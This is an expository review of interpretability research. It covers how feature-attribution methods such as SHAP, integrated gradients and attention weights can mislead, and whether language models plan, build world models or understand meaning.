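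Recognising photographs does not prove that a network explains human vision, though defenders of these models can fairly answer that a theory of vision must eventually account for photographs. For many findings, it is also unclear what a model should reproduce. In *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, for example, Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021) ask whether a network should be subject to visual illusions. Without an answer, nobody can say whether a network that is not subject to them has failed.

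A network can be useful to neuroscience even if it is hard to understand. Crook and Kästner argue in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* that scientists want to understand the brain, not the model, and that a complicated model may help them more than a simple one if they do the work of interpreting it. But ranking models by predictive score gives scientists no reason to do that work.

### Which things look alike

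People and networks can agree on every label and still disagree about which things resemble each other. Researchers therefore ask people to pick the odd one out of three pictures, or to say which of two distorted image patches is closer to an original, and compare the answers with distances between a network's activation vectors. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings on what makes networks agree with people. In 2023 Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the training data and the training goal mattered more than the network's design. In 2024 another team found that image generators matched people's odd-one-out choices no better than ordinary classifiers.

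Comparisons of this kind usually involve networks that differ in many ways at once. Chang Ortega and colleagues changed only the training goal. A classifier learns the probability of a label given an image, p(y | x), while a generative model learns how probable the image itself is, p(x). A single network can learn both, because

$$\log p(x, y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

The researchers trained networks of the same design with different weights on the two terms, from pure classification to pure image modelling, and compared them with people on six tests. One test used the distorted patches, and the other five measured judgements of surface gloss, uncertainty about ambiguous pictures, error consistency, choices between shape and texture, and which regions of a picture matter for recognition.

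On all six tests, the network most like people was one trained on a mixture, often with roughly equal weights. Because the tests are so different, the result is unlikely to be a quirk of any one of them. This matters because the test of shape against texture used the same conflicting pictures that Burgert's and Kim's teams had criticised.

The mixture may work without making the network process images as a brain does. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite 2026 work by Wolff and others, who found that blurring an ordinary classifier's input is a much easier way to get part of the apparent advantage of generative models in shape bias and agreement with people.

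## What an importance score says about a decision

Lapuschkin's team used a heatmap to find the source tag on the horse photographs, then confirmed that the program relied on the tag by pasting it onto a picture of a car. People often skip this confirmation and assume that the bright pixels of a heatmap, or the input variables with the highest scores, are what the network based its decision on.

The developers of LIME encouraged this reading in 2016. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME presents sneezing and headache as contributing to the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. They wrote that a doctor can use this information to "make an informed decision about whether to trust the model's prediction". *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) uses the example to illustrate what people hope to get from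 feature attribution, the family of methods that score each input variable. A doctor who follows this advice assumes that a high score identifies something the model used, and that whatever the model used is related to flu. Either assumption can be false even when the method computes the scores correctly.

### How the scores work

The simplest score is the gradient, ∂f/∂x, the rate at which the model's output changes as one input variable moves slightly from its current value. In a linear model, the gradient is the variable's weight. Gradients can miss a variable that matters. Suppose a model's output equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

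Integrated gradients avoid this problem by comparing the input x with a baseline x′, such as an all-black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the variable has moved:

$$e_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_j}\,dt$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the path's length of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole rise in the output.

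Shapley values come from a 1953 rule for dividing the winnings of a game among players who won them together. Here the input variables are the players and the model's output is the winnings. With two variables, the score of the first is

$$e_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

where v is the output when the model has only the listed variables. The score averages what the variable adds when it comes first and when it comes second. If a bank's model approves only people who have a job and no debts, neither fact achieves anything alone, and each gets a score of ½ for an applicant with both. SHAP, the most popular version, replaces the missing variables with values from other examples and averages the outputs. Thirty variables already have more than a billion subsets, so the software works with a sample of them.

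### Heatmaps of networks that have learned nothing

A heatmap cannot show what a network has learned if it looks much the same for a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, with random numbers block by block, starting at the output. After each step, they recomputed the heatmaps for the same photographs.

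Another test used networks trained on pictures with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. A heatmap that explains what a network has learned about digits should therefore change when the network is trained on labels that don't match the digits.

Some methods failed badly. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the layers, produced nearly the same heatmap no matter how many blocks were random. Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which uses the last layer of filters to highlight regions. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after many blocks had become random, but the pixels that counted for and against the label had changed.

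The bird stays visible because integrated gradients, with a black baseline, multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own brightness, so the picture shows through even if the gradients are random. Adebayo and colleagues also found that several methods gave heatmaps strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. People are likely to accept an outline of a bird because it looks like a good explanation for the label "bird".

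Later researchers applied the test more widely. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found the same ghostly bird with another popular method, layer-wise relevance propagation, and removed much of it by changing the method. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reported that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the test to networks that locate objects in a picture.

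Failing the test is a good reason not to use a method to find faults in a model. Passing shows only that the heatmap depends on the model's weights, and a heatmap can do that and still be wrong. The gradient of a linear model, for example, always passes because it is the list of weights.

### Attention weights

Language researchers treated attention weights as a ready-made score of how much each word contributed to the output. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this in *Attention is not Explanation*, using recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, keep a vector for each word and combine the vectors in a single attention step.

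One network gave a film review a score of 0.01, meaning strongly negative, and put much of its attention on "waste" in "what a waste of time". Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the network fixed and found a different set of attention weights that favoured "was" but still produced a score of 0.01. Shuffling the attention weights at random changed the score by a median of only 0.006.

They also compared the ranking of words by attention with the ranking by gradients, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The average was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for posts about hockey and baseball. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, both figures were about 0.65. This contrast suggests that the rankings differ partly because a recurrent network's vector for "was" already contains information about the words around it, so attention to that position is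 not necessarily attention to that word.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one. An average film review in the collection has 179 tokens, so many different weightings can produce the same single number as the model's output. Jain and Wallace had also detached the attention weights from the layers that compute them and searched for substitutes separately for each review, so the substitute weights did not come from a trained network.

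Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained versions of the networks with equal weights on every word to check whether attention was needed. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a news-topic classifier scored 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with attention, so altering its attention could have changed very little. Attention mattered more for detecting diabetes from hospital notes, where the scores were 0.706 with equal weights and 0.775 with attention.

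They also trained whole networks to make similar predictions to the original network's with different attention weights, then gave both the original and alternative weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its context. On film reviews, the simpler network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones, so the original weights had picked out words that were also useful to a different model. For classifying types of anaemia, however, the alternative weights worked just as well as the originals.

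Neither side refuted the other, partly because they expected different things from an explanation. Jain and Wallace wanted to know whether the highlighted words caused the output, while Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights contain some information about which words matter. A 2019 experiment by Serrano and Smith fits both views. According to *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), they set the highest attention weight to zero and found that the prediction often stayed the same, although the words with the highest weights generally had more influence than those with the lowest. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes a way to train a network to give certain words little attention while still relying on them, so low attention doesn't prove that a network ignores a word.

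In 2024, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* still found no definitive theoretical support for either side. Most of these experiments used networks with one attention step, whereas a transformer has many, each mixing vectors that earlier steps have already mixed. Researchers continue to use attention as a partial explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses attention to highlight sentences in legal cases. It also deletes the sentences with the most attention to see whether the prediction changes, which is better evidence than the weights alone.

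### A variable that only removes noise

Even deletion can mislead, because a model may need a variable that is unrelated to the thing it predicts. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. It improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another variable. For example, a cook who weighs flour in a bowl has to subtract the bowl's weight to get the right answer, although that weight is no evidence of how much flour is in the bowl.

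Haufe and colleagues give a minimal example. A model has to predict Y from two measurements, X₁ and X₂, where X₂ is unrelated to Y and

$$X_1 = Y - X_2$$

Adding the measurements X₁ and X₂ gives Y exactly, so the best linear model gives each a weight of 1, even though X₂ alone predicts Y no better than guessing.

The scores for a single case can be even more misleading. Suppose Y is always +1 or −1, and in one case Y is +1 and X₂ is 3, so X₁ is −2. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give X₂ a score of 3 and X₁ a score of −2. SHAP gives the same scores if both measurements average zero in the data. X₁ is the only measurement related to Y, but someone reading these scores would conclude that X₂ was the reason for the positive prediction and that X₁ counted against it.

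Real noise rarely cancels so neatly. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out a case in which X₁ is Y plus noise with standard deviation s₁, and X₂ is noise with standard deviation s₂. The two kinds of noise have a correlation of c. The best estimate of the noise in X₁ is then X₂ times cs₁/s₂, and the best model subtracts it:

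$$f(x) \propto x_1 - \frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}\,x_2$$

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the multiplier is 0.8 × 0.894/0.707, or about 1.01, so the unrelated variable has slightly more weight than the informative one. This weighting is appropriate, because the model classifies about 97% of cases correctly with both variables and only 87% with X₁ alone. If the correlation were 0.9 and s₁ were 2.5 times s₂, the unrelated variable would have more than twice the weight of the informative one.

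Wilming and colleagues derived the scores that common methods produce in this case. Gradients, LIME, integrated gradients and SHAP all give X₂ a nonzero score, and counterfactual explanations recommend changing it. Deleting X₂ or shuffling its values makes the model less accurate, so a deletion test would confirm that X₂ is important. The readable models that Rudin recommends have the same problem. Anyone can read a linear model's weights, but they don't show whether the model uses a variable as evidence or to correct another variable.

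A few methods give X₂ a score of exactly zero. One of them, Pattern, measures how each variable varies with the model's output across the data. It succeeds because it accounts for how the variables relate to one another, which the weights alone do not show. Versions now exist for some nonlinear models. Most of this work comes from Haufe's group, but the example is simple enough for anyone to check.

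### What it means to use a variable

Whether the model in the minimal example "uses" X₂ depends on what the word means:

| Question about the model that adds X₁ and X₂ | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output change if someone edits only this number? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the model get worse without it? | Yes | Yes |
| Across real cases, does the output vary with it? | Yes | No |
| Is it evidence about Y on its own? | Yes | No |
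| Would changing it in the world change Y? | No | No |

The third answer for X₂ may look odd. In real cases, when X₂ is higher, X₁ is lower by the same amount, so the sum stays the same. Changing X₂ alone would change the output, but that never happens in the data.

These differences matter when people look for discrimination. If sex gets a high score in a hiring model, the model may be using sex as evidence of how well someone will work. Or it may be using sex to correct another measurement for a difference between men and women that has nothing to do with the job. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a medical example. A disease is equally common in both sexes, but the normal level of the substance that reveals it differs. A good model corrects for sex, and a clinician who sees that sex is "important"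 may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease.

Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should give a nonzero score only to variables that are statistically associated with the target. This would help the clinician but not an engineer, who needs to know that a faulty reading of X₂ will ruin the prediction. The criterion also applies to each variable separately. If a light is on when exactly one of two randomly set switches is up, neither switch alone is associated with the light, but together they determine it. A method that met the criterion would give both switches a score of zero. Wilming and colleagues leave such interactions to future work.

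### The same score for opposite models

Someone refused a loan may want to know only whether a higher income would have helped. An auditor may want to know whether a model responds at all to a watermark on an X-ray. Both questions are about how the model behaves near a particular input, so the suppressor problem need not matter here. But *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot be relied on even for these questions.

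The proof covers every method with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output over the baseline:

$$\sum_j e_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

A scoring method is linear if, for any model that adds up separate functions of each variable, each variable gets the same score as it would if its own function were the whole model. Developers advertise such properties as reasons to trust a method.

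A model that depends only on income shows why linearity and completeness cause trouble. Linearity lets us ignore the other variables, and completeness then fixes the score for income as the output at the applicant's income minus the average output over the baseline. That difference doesn't show whether the output rises or falls as income increases, either near the applicant's income or near the baseline.

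Suppose the output is 0 at the baseline income of zero and 0.6 at the applicant's income of $50,000. In one model the output is still rising at $50,000, while in another it peaks at $40,000 and then falls. Income gets a score of 0.6 in both, but a small raise would help the applicant under the first model and hurt under the second.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that this is always possible. For any behaviour near the input and any score, they can construct a model that has both, by bending the function far from the input until the average comes out right. They then treat the user as someone testing a hypothesis, such as "the output rises with income". Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of answering correctly when the hypothesis is false and when it is true, each for the least favourable model. However the user interprets the score,

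$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit.

The result depends on several assumptions. The user must rely on the score alone, and the baseline must include something outside the neighbourhood in question (one training example is enough). The set of possible models must also include functions made of a few straight pieces, as it does for neural networks of reasonable size. The methods do work for linear models because those models don't meet this last condition.

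The most important assumption is that the guarantee has to hold for every model in the set, including ones that training might never produce. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how often the scores are misleading in practice. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed one variable at a time by up to 10% of its range. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing, both at predicting whether increasing a variable would raise the output and at identifying which variables the model was sensitive to.

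No method beat guessing by much on images, but gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. The image experiments tested single pixels, and people don't read a heatmap one pixel at a time, so these experiments are weaker evidence against the usual practice than the tabular ones.

Someone who wants to know what a model would decide if an applicant earned more should therefore change the income and run the model again. Testing many variables takes many more runs. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of cases in which the model responds, with no false alarms, provided its output can't change too abruptly. That is feasible, but the number of runs grows exponentially as pixels are added.

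### Two variables with the same information

Rankings raise a further problem when input variables are strongly correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility*, published by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads in May 2026, concerns three properties people want from a ranking of variables by importance. Here, a ranking is faithful if it agrees with the model's scores, stable if it stays the same when the developer retrains the model, and complete if it puts every pair of variables in order.

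The proof starts with two variables, A and B, that carry nearly the same information, so that two training runs produce equally good models, the first scoring A above B and the second scoring B above A. A complete ranking must place one variable above the other, say A above B. If the ranking is stable, it keeps that order for the second model, so it is not faithful to that model.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They give the example of a credit model that uses annual income and the debt-to-income ratio. Across 20 training runs, they say, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. They propose averaging the scores over at least 25 separately trained models, which gives a stable ranking but leaves interchangeable variables tied.

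The paper's estimates of the problem's severity are less reliable than its proof. For boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, one formula predicts that when two variables have a correlation of 0.9, the model will use one 5.3 times as often as the other. In the paper's own simulations, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

The scores can all be correct even if the ranking is unstable. If one model relies mostly on income and its replacement mostly on debt, the ranking should change. The bank judged the applicant with one model, and averaging over 24 others could hide what that model did. The average is better for someone who wants to know which variables matter for repaying loans in general, because whether a single model relies on A or B is partly an accident of training. Caraker and colleagues draw the same distinction, and say that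 SHAP correctly computes the Shapley values for each model.

### Where the mistake lies

Freiesleben and König make this defence for feature attribution as a whole. A short explanation of a complicated model must leave out most of the model, so it cannot be faithful in every respect. They write that someone may be able to fool SHAP or LIME, but not every method all the time. They conclude that people should combine several methods, and that developers should explain what a high, negative or near-zero score means and when to use something else.

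The results so far mostly support them. Integrated gradients give X₂ a score of 3 because X₂ contributes 3 to the sum, and the loan applicant in Bilodeau's example mistakes a difference from a baseline for a slope. But developers are also at fault, not just users. Haufe and colleagues point out that LIME's developers never defined which variables it should highlight, so there is no standard for judging its results wrong.

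Some scores also depend on how a model treats inputs that could never occur. When Y is always +1 or −1, X₁ and X₂ always add up to +1 or −1. SHAP may keep X₁ at −2 and take an X₂ of −1 from another case, which makes the sum −3. Freiesleben and König object to this kind of probing because models behave erratically on inputs unlike their training data, and two models that agree on all realistic cases may disagree on these. They accept it for finding bugs but not for most other purposes. But restricting SHAP to realistic combinations does not remove the suppressor problem. Wilming and colleagues found that a version of SHAP that accounts for the correlations still gives X₂ a nonzero score.

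Much of the confusion comes from failing to say whether an explanation is supposed to explain the model's prediction or the thing in the world that the model predicts. A bank customer who wants approval needs to know what would change the prediction, but a doctor who wants to save a patient needs to know what would change the outcome. A treatment that improves the predicted risk may do nothing for the patient. If a disease causes a symptom, for example, a model can use the symptom to predict the disease, but relieving the symptom won't cure the disease. Haufe and colleagues call it irresponsible to apply recommendations drawn from the model to the real outcome.

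Refining the scores cannot close this gap by itself. Which actions would get a person a better decision depends on how the variables affect one another. A new job, for example, changes income, savings and perhaps address. Haufe and colleagues cite a proof by Karimi and others that finding the best actions generally requires complete knowledge of these causal relations, which nobody can recover from observed data alone.

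Scientists face the same gap when they hope to learn from a network that predicts well. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart discusses networks that forecast the weather almost as accurately as a leading conventional model, although their developers built in almost no meteorology. Beisbart argues that to understand why a storm occurred, a person needs a correct explanation, good grounds for accepting it and the ability to reason with it. A network could supply the explanation only if it contained one, and scientists typically don't know whether it does.

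The philosopher Emily Sullivan is more optimistic and thinks scientists can understand a phenomenon through an opaque model. Beisbart thinks the two views are compatible, because scientists can use a network to gather information for an explanation that they then work out by other means. An importance score can help with this by suggesting which variable to investigate, but scientists have to study the weather itself to establish whether the variable is a cause, an effect or a suppressor.

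## Whether language models only repeat statistics

A network can forecast the weather well without anyone knowing whether it contains an explanation of storms. Language models raise the same question, and people tend to answer it too quickly. Some infer from how a language model is trained that it only continues a text according to which words usually follow which. Others take a fluent, apt answer as proof that the model understands its subject as a person would.

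### The octopus and the parrot

The best-known argument for the sceptical view comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They separate form, the observable marks or sounds of a language, from meaning, which they define as a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

between expressions E and communicative intents I, roughly what speakers want to get across. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. Their argument has four steps:

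1. Meaning connects expressions with something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open.
2. A language model's training data consists only of expressions.
3. Expressions alone do not contain enough information to work out what they connect to.
4. Therefore a system that learns only from such data cannot learn meaning, however much of it there is.

Most of the dispute is about the third step, which Bender and Koller support with thought experiments. In one, two English speakers on separate islands chat over an undersea cable. An octopus that is good at statistics taps the cable, learns to predict one speaker's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It handles small talk well. But when the other islander describes a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus has never seen rope or a coconut, so it can only send a remark that followed similar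 messages before. When she asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it can't give useful advice. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

Bender and Koller also imagine a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub but has never seen a program run. They say it could not work out what a program outputs. Colleagues objected that the code includes unit tests, which state the output a program should give for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn something about meaning from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

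That reply is a bigger concession than intended, because a unit test is also text for a language model to predict, and a model that works out what the program does will predict the expected output better. Ordinary writing contains similar evidence, because people describe both what they did and what happened as a result.

The bear example is also no longer convincing, since current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller say that the amount of text is irrelevant, so one can't defend their argument by saying that chatbots have read far more than the octopus. A better defence is that the argument doesn't apply to these chatbots, because Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict text. They allow that further training on other tasks, or on text paired with pictures, might teach some meaning, and developers now routinely train chatbots on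 human ratings and often on images.

Some of their claims would be hard to refute with any evidence of a model's performance. They grant that accurate translation by a model trained only on text would seem to contradict them, but they would then conclude that translation doesn't require understanding.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the sceptical view its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They call a language model "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by probabilities and without any reference to meaning. They explain that people see meaning in the output because readers automatically form a picture of a writer's beliefs and intentions, even when the text has no writer, and so supply some of the coherence they find. Much of the paper concerns the harm biased and undocumented training data can cause, and those warnings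 don't depend on the claim about meaning.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, cites experiments on BERT as evidence that no understanding was taking place. In one, Niven and Kao changed a test of reasoning about arguments so that the presence of certain words no longer gave away the answer, and BERT's score fell from good to chance. This exposed a shortcut in one model on one test. Bender, Gebru and colleagues also made a much broader claim, that a language model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world". They inferred this from what the training data lacked. Othello-GPT, which learned to keep track of a board from lists of moves, is a small counterexample.

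### What the training objective leaves open

A popular sceptical argument is that a language model cannot be reasoning because it only predicts the next word. Millière and Buckner (2024) call this the redescription fallacy in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. The same logic would imply that a piano cannot produce harmony because it only strikes strings with hammers, and that a brain cannot think because its neurons only fire. A low-level description rules out a higher-level ability only if there is evidence that a system of that kind cannot have it.

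Biologists routinely work with several levels of description, and an explanation at one level doesn't make an explanation at another false. Williams and colleagues point out that a neuron's firing may be a basic step in one explanation, while another explains the firing itself by ion channels opening and closing.

Saying that a language model "predicts the next word" explains little, because this is true of everything it writes. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, compares a case about baseball with one about baking. The model predicts the next token in both, so that fact alone doesn't explain why it gave a particular output.

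The mathematics of prediction shows how little the objective rules out. The probability of any text is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = P(x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdots P(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

The probability of any text can be written as a product of next-token probabilities, even if the text is a novel whose author planned the ending in advance. A model that predicted the novelist's next token perfectly would therefore produce each text with the same probability as the novelist. The training objective requires the model to predict one token at a time, but it doesn't specify how the model computes each prediction. For example, a model will continue "4,817 × 362 =" more accurately if it can multiply.

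A later survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), traces the fallacy to two mistakes. People forget that developers train models further on tasks other than predicting text, and they confuse the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what it does.

The training objective does constrain a model, because it rewards whatever helps predict the text, whether that is a fact or a popular error in the data. A transformer also does a limited amount of computation for each token, and Millière and Buckner note that this provably limits what it can compute. It can solve more kinds of problems by writing out intermediate steps.

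A model may also learn bad habits in training. During training, it always sees the correct text up to the current token, but when it writes, it has to continue from its own words. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes these two situations and attributes some failures to next-token training itself, whereas critics usually blame the model's inability to go back and correct a word. The paper also cites evidence that language models are better than people at guessing the next token of web text, but adds that they might still be bad at planning.

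### A rhyme chosen before the line

Finding out whether a model plans therefore requires examining the model itself. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the attribution graphs that had revealed the Texas step in its answer about Dallas. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

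Features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The graph also linked the "rabbit" features to the choice of "like" several words before the rhyme, so they influenced both the rhyme and how the model got to it.

To test this, the researchers changed the features at the line break and let the model continue. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They also strengthened a feature for "green" taken from another poem. After a first line about the gentle light of the moon, the model then wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead of "Illuminating the peaceful night". Across 25 poems, it ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. In the rabbit poem, the same change at any other position did not affect the last word.

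This is strong evidence of planning, if planning means only that the model settles on a later word and uses it to choose the earlier ones. The team found such features in only about half of the poems it investigated, so either the tool missed them in the rest or the model does not always plan. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* contrasted the discovery with the view that AI models are merely "sophisticated autocomplete machines". The discovery refutes one version of that view, that a model can't look beyond the next word.

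The rhyming result is weaker evidence against Bender and Koller, because rhyme is a matter of form. The octopus in their thought experiment could learn to rhyme "rabbit" with "grab it" without ever having seen a rabbit.

Other experiments give more direct evidence that Haiku uses more than surface patterns. When researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it relied partly on the same features in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt, it gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. If Haiku only stored which words follow which, it would need a separate entry for every language.

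The model also reused arithmetic in places that don't look like sums. One feature was active when Haiku added a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. It was also active in a list of scientific references, where the model had to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is the volume number added to 1959, so 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's answer changed to 1998. If the model had memorised the year, swapping one addition for another should not have changed the last digit so predictably.

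### Good directions from a bad map

Fluent output is not good evidence of understanding. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in a huge list people had written in advance. Its answers are as good as a person's, but most philosophers deny that it is intelligent. Language models are not Blockheads. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that they have a limited capacity to memorise and that they produce text found nowhere in their training data. But a model could still get many answers right by a method that fails in slightly unfamiliar cases.

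Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show that a program can easily pass the usual tests without keeping track of the game it is playing. Suppose two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, and a program picks a column at random without looking at the grid. A move is illegal only if the column is full, so the program's next move is legal in more than 99% of positions. Someone who judged the program only by whether its next move was legal would conclude that it had almost mastered the game.

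A stricter test looks at longer continuations. If two sequences of moves, s₁ and s₂, lead to the same position, exactly the same moves can follow. A model m that keeps track of the position should therefore satisfy

$$L_m(s_1) = L_m(s_2)$$

where L_m(s) is the set of continuations to which the model gives more than a negligible probability after s. The model should also accept different continuations when two sequences lead to different positions.

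Vafa and colleagues applied this test to transformers trained to give directions in Manhattan. Their map, based on real streets and taxi rides, had 4,580 intersections. Each training example listed a starting point, a destination and the compass direction of every turn between them. They trained one model on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest under varying traffic, and another on routes that wandered at random. On journeys not in the training data, 96% to 99% of the models' routes were possible, and 97% of those from the shortest-route model were the shortest available.

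| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds current location | Same continuations after two routes to one place | Possible routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 8% |
| Shortest in varying traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

(The figures of 100% for legal turns are rounded, since every model made some mistakes.)

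The last column comes from an experiment in which the researchers sometimes forced a detour by replacing the model's chosen turn with another legal one. When they did this at only 1% of turns, the share of the shortest-route model's routes that were possible fell from 99% to 69%. Judging from the training data, an average route had just under 40 turns, so about a third of journeys would include a detour at that rate. Apparently, a single detour was usually enough to make the model produce an impossible route.

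The street map implied by the random-route model's directions had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Adding random errors to correct directions at the model's error rate produced a map much closer to Manhattan, so occasional random errors alone don't explain the model's map.

The word "incoherent", which Vafa and colleagues use for all three models, is too strong for the model trained on random routes. That model nearly always distinguished different locations, and 97% of its routes were still possible when the researchers forced detours at half of the turns. The test of whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes to the same place is also strict. It can count a failure when a turn's probability is slightly above 1% after one route and slightly below 1% after the other, although the researchers did try other thresholds.

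What a model learns therefore depends heavily on its training data. A model trained only on efficient routes rarely has to recover from a wrong turn, so it gains little from learning the streets beside its route. Experiments with Othello gave the same result. The copy of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on both tests and played on almost perfectly after forced moves, while the copy trained on championship games failed immediately. Millière and Buckner cite these results when they call Othello-GPT a "bag of heuristics", or a collection of local rules, but the results support that description only for the championship copy.

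Planets provided a harder test. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other researchers trained a transformer to predict orbits, which it did very accurately. They then asked whether it had learned what Kepler knew or what Newton knew. Kepler described the paths of the planets, while Newton explained them by a force between two masses,

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A model can predict an orbit by continuing the curve, without computing any force.

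Researchers tested whether a model had organised what it learned around Newton's law by giving it a small amount of information about a new task and examining how it extrapolated. A model that had done so should easily learn to predict forces. They then used a program to search for a formula that fit the model's predictions, and the formula it found was physically nonsensical. Models that did better on such tests also adapted better to new tasks that depended on the same underlying laws.

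*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that gravity failed to emerge even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and asks why. According to its subtitle, a network's inductive biases (its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others) guide which kind of world model it learns. So although the orbit result shows that a transformer can make excellent predictions without learning physical laws, it does not show that transformers in general can't learn them.

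Researchers need to interpret a model's failures as carefully as its successes. Millière describes a study in which GPT-2 did worse than people on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. The people had received examples, instructions and feedback, but the model had not. When Andrew Lampinen later gave language models comparable examples, the models did better than people even in the hardest condition.

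### New theorems

In October 2026, AI systems produced proofs that settled questions mathematicians had left open. These proofs refute the claim of some sceptics that models, though they do more than copy, can only recombine results that people have already found.

Language models can produce results and constructions that are missing from their training data. Sceptics who say that models only recombine things are right in the sense that every proof combines rules of inference that mathematicians already accept, but this is also true of human mathematicians.

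Researchers do not yet know how the models produce these proofs. A proof is correct if each step follows from earlier ones, so its correctness does not show how the model found it. A model might use a general method of reasoning, match problems to a large stock of techniques, or do both. Before these proofs appeared, Millière and Buckner noted that models able to solve advanced mathematical problems could still fail on variations of trick questions, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Sceptics take such failures as a sign that models rely on familiar patterns. To find out which methods a model uses, researchers would have to examine its internal computations, as they did with the rhymes.

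Success in mathematics also does little to weaken Bender and Koller's argument, because a theorem about abstract problems can be correct whether or not the system that proved it can connect the word "coconut" to actual coconuts.

### What would count as understanding

Some of the disagreement would remain even if researchers could trace every step of a model's computation, because people mean different things by "understand". Many accounts concern whether a model's words have meaning, which is not quite the same as whether the model understands them.

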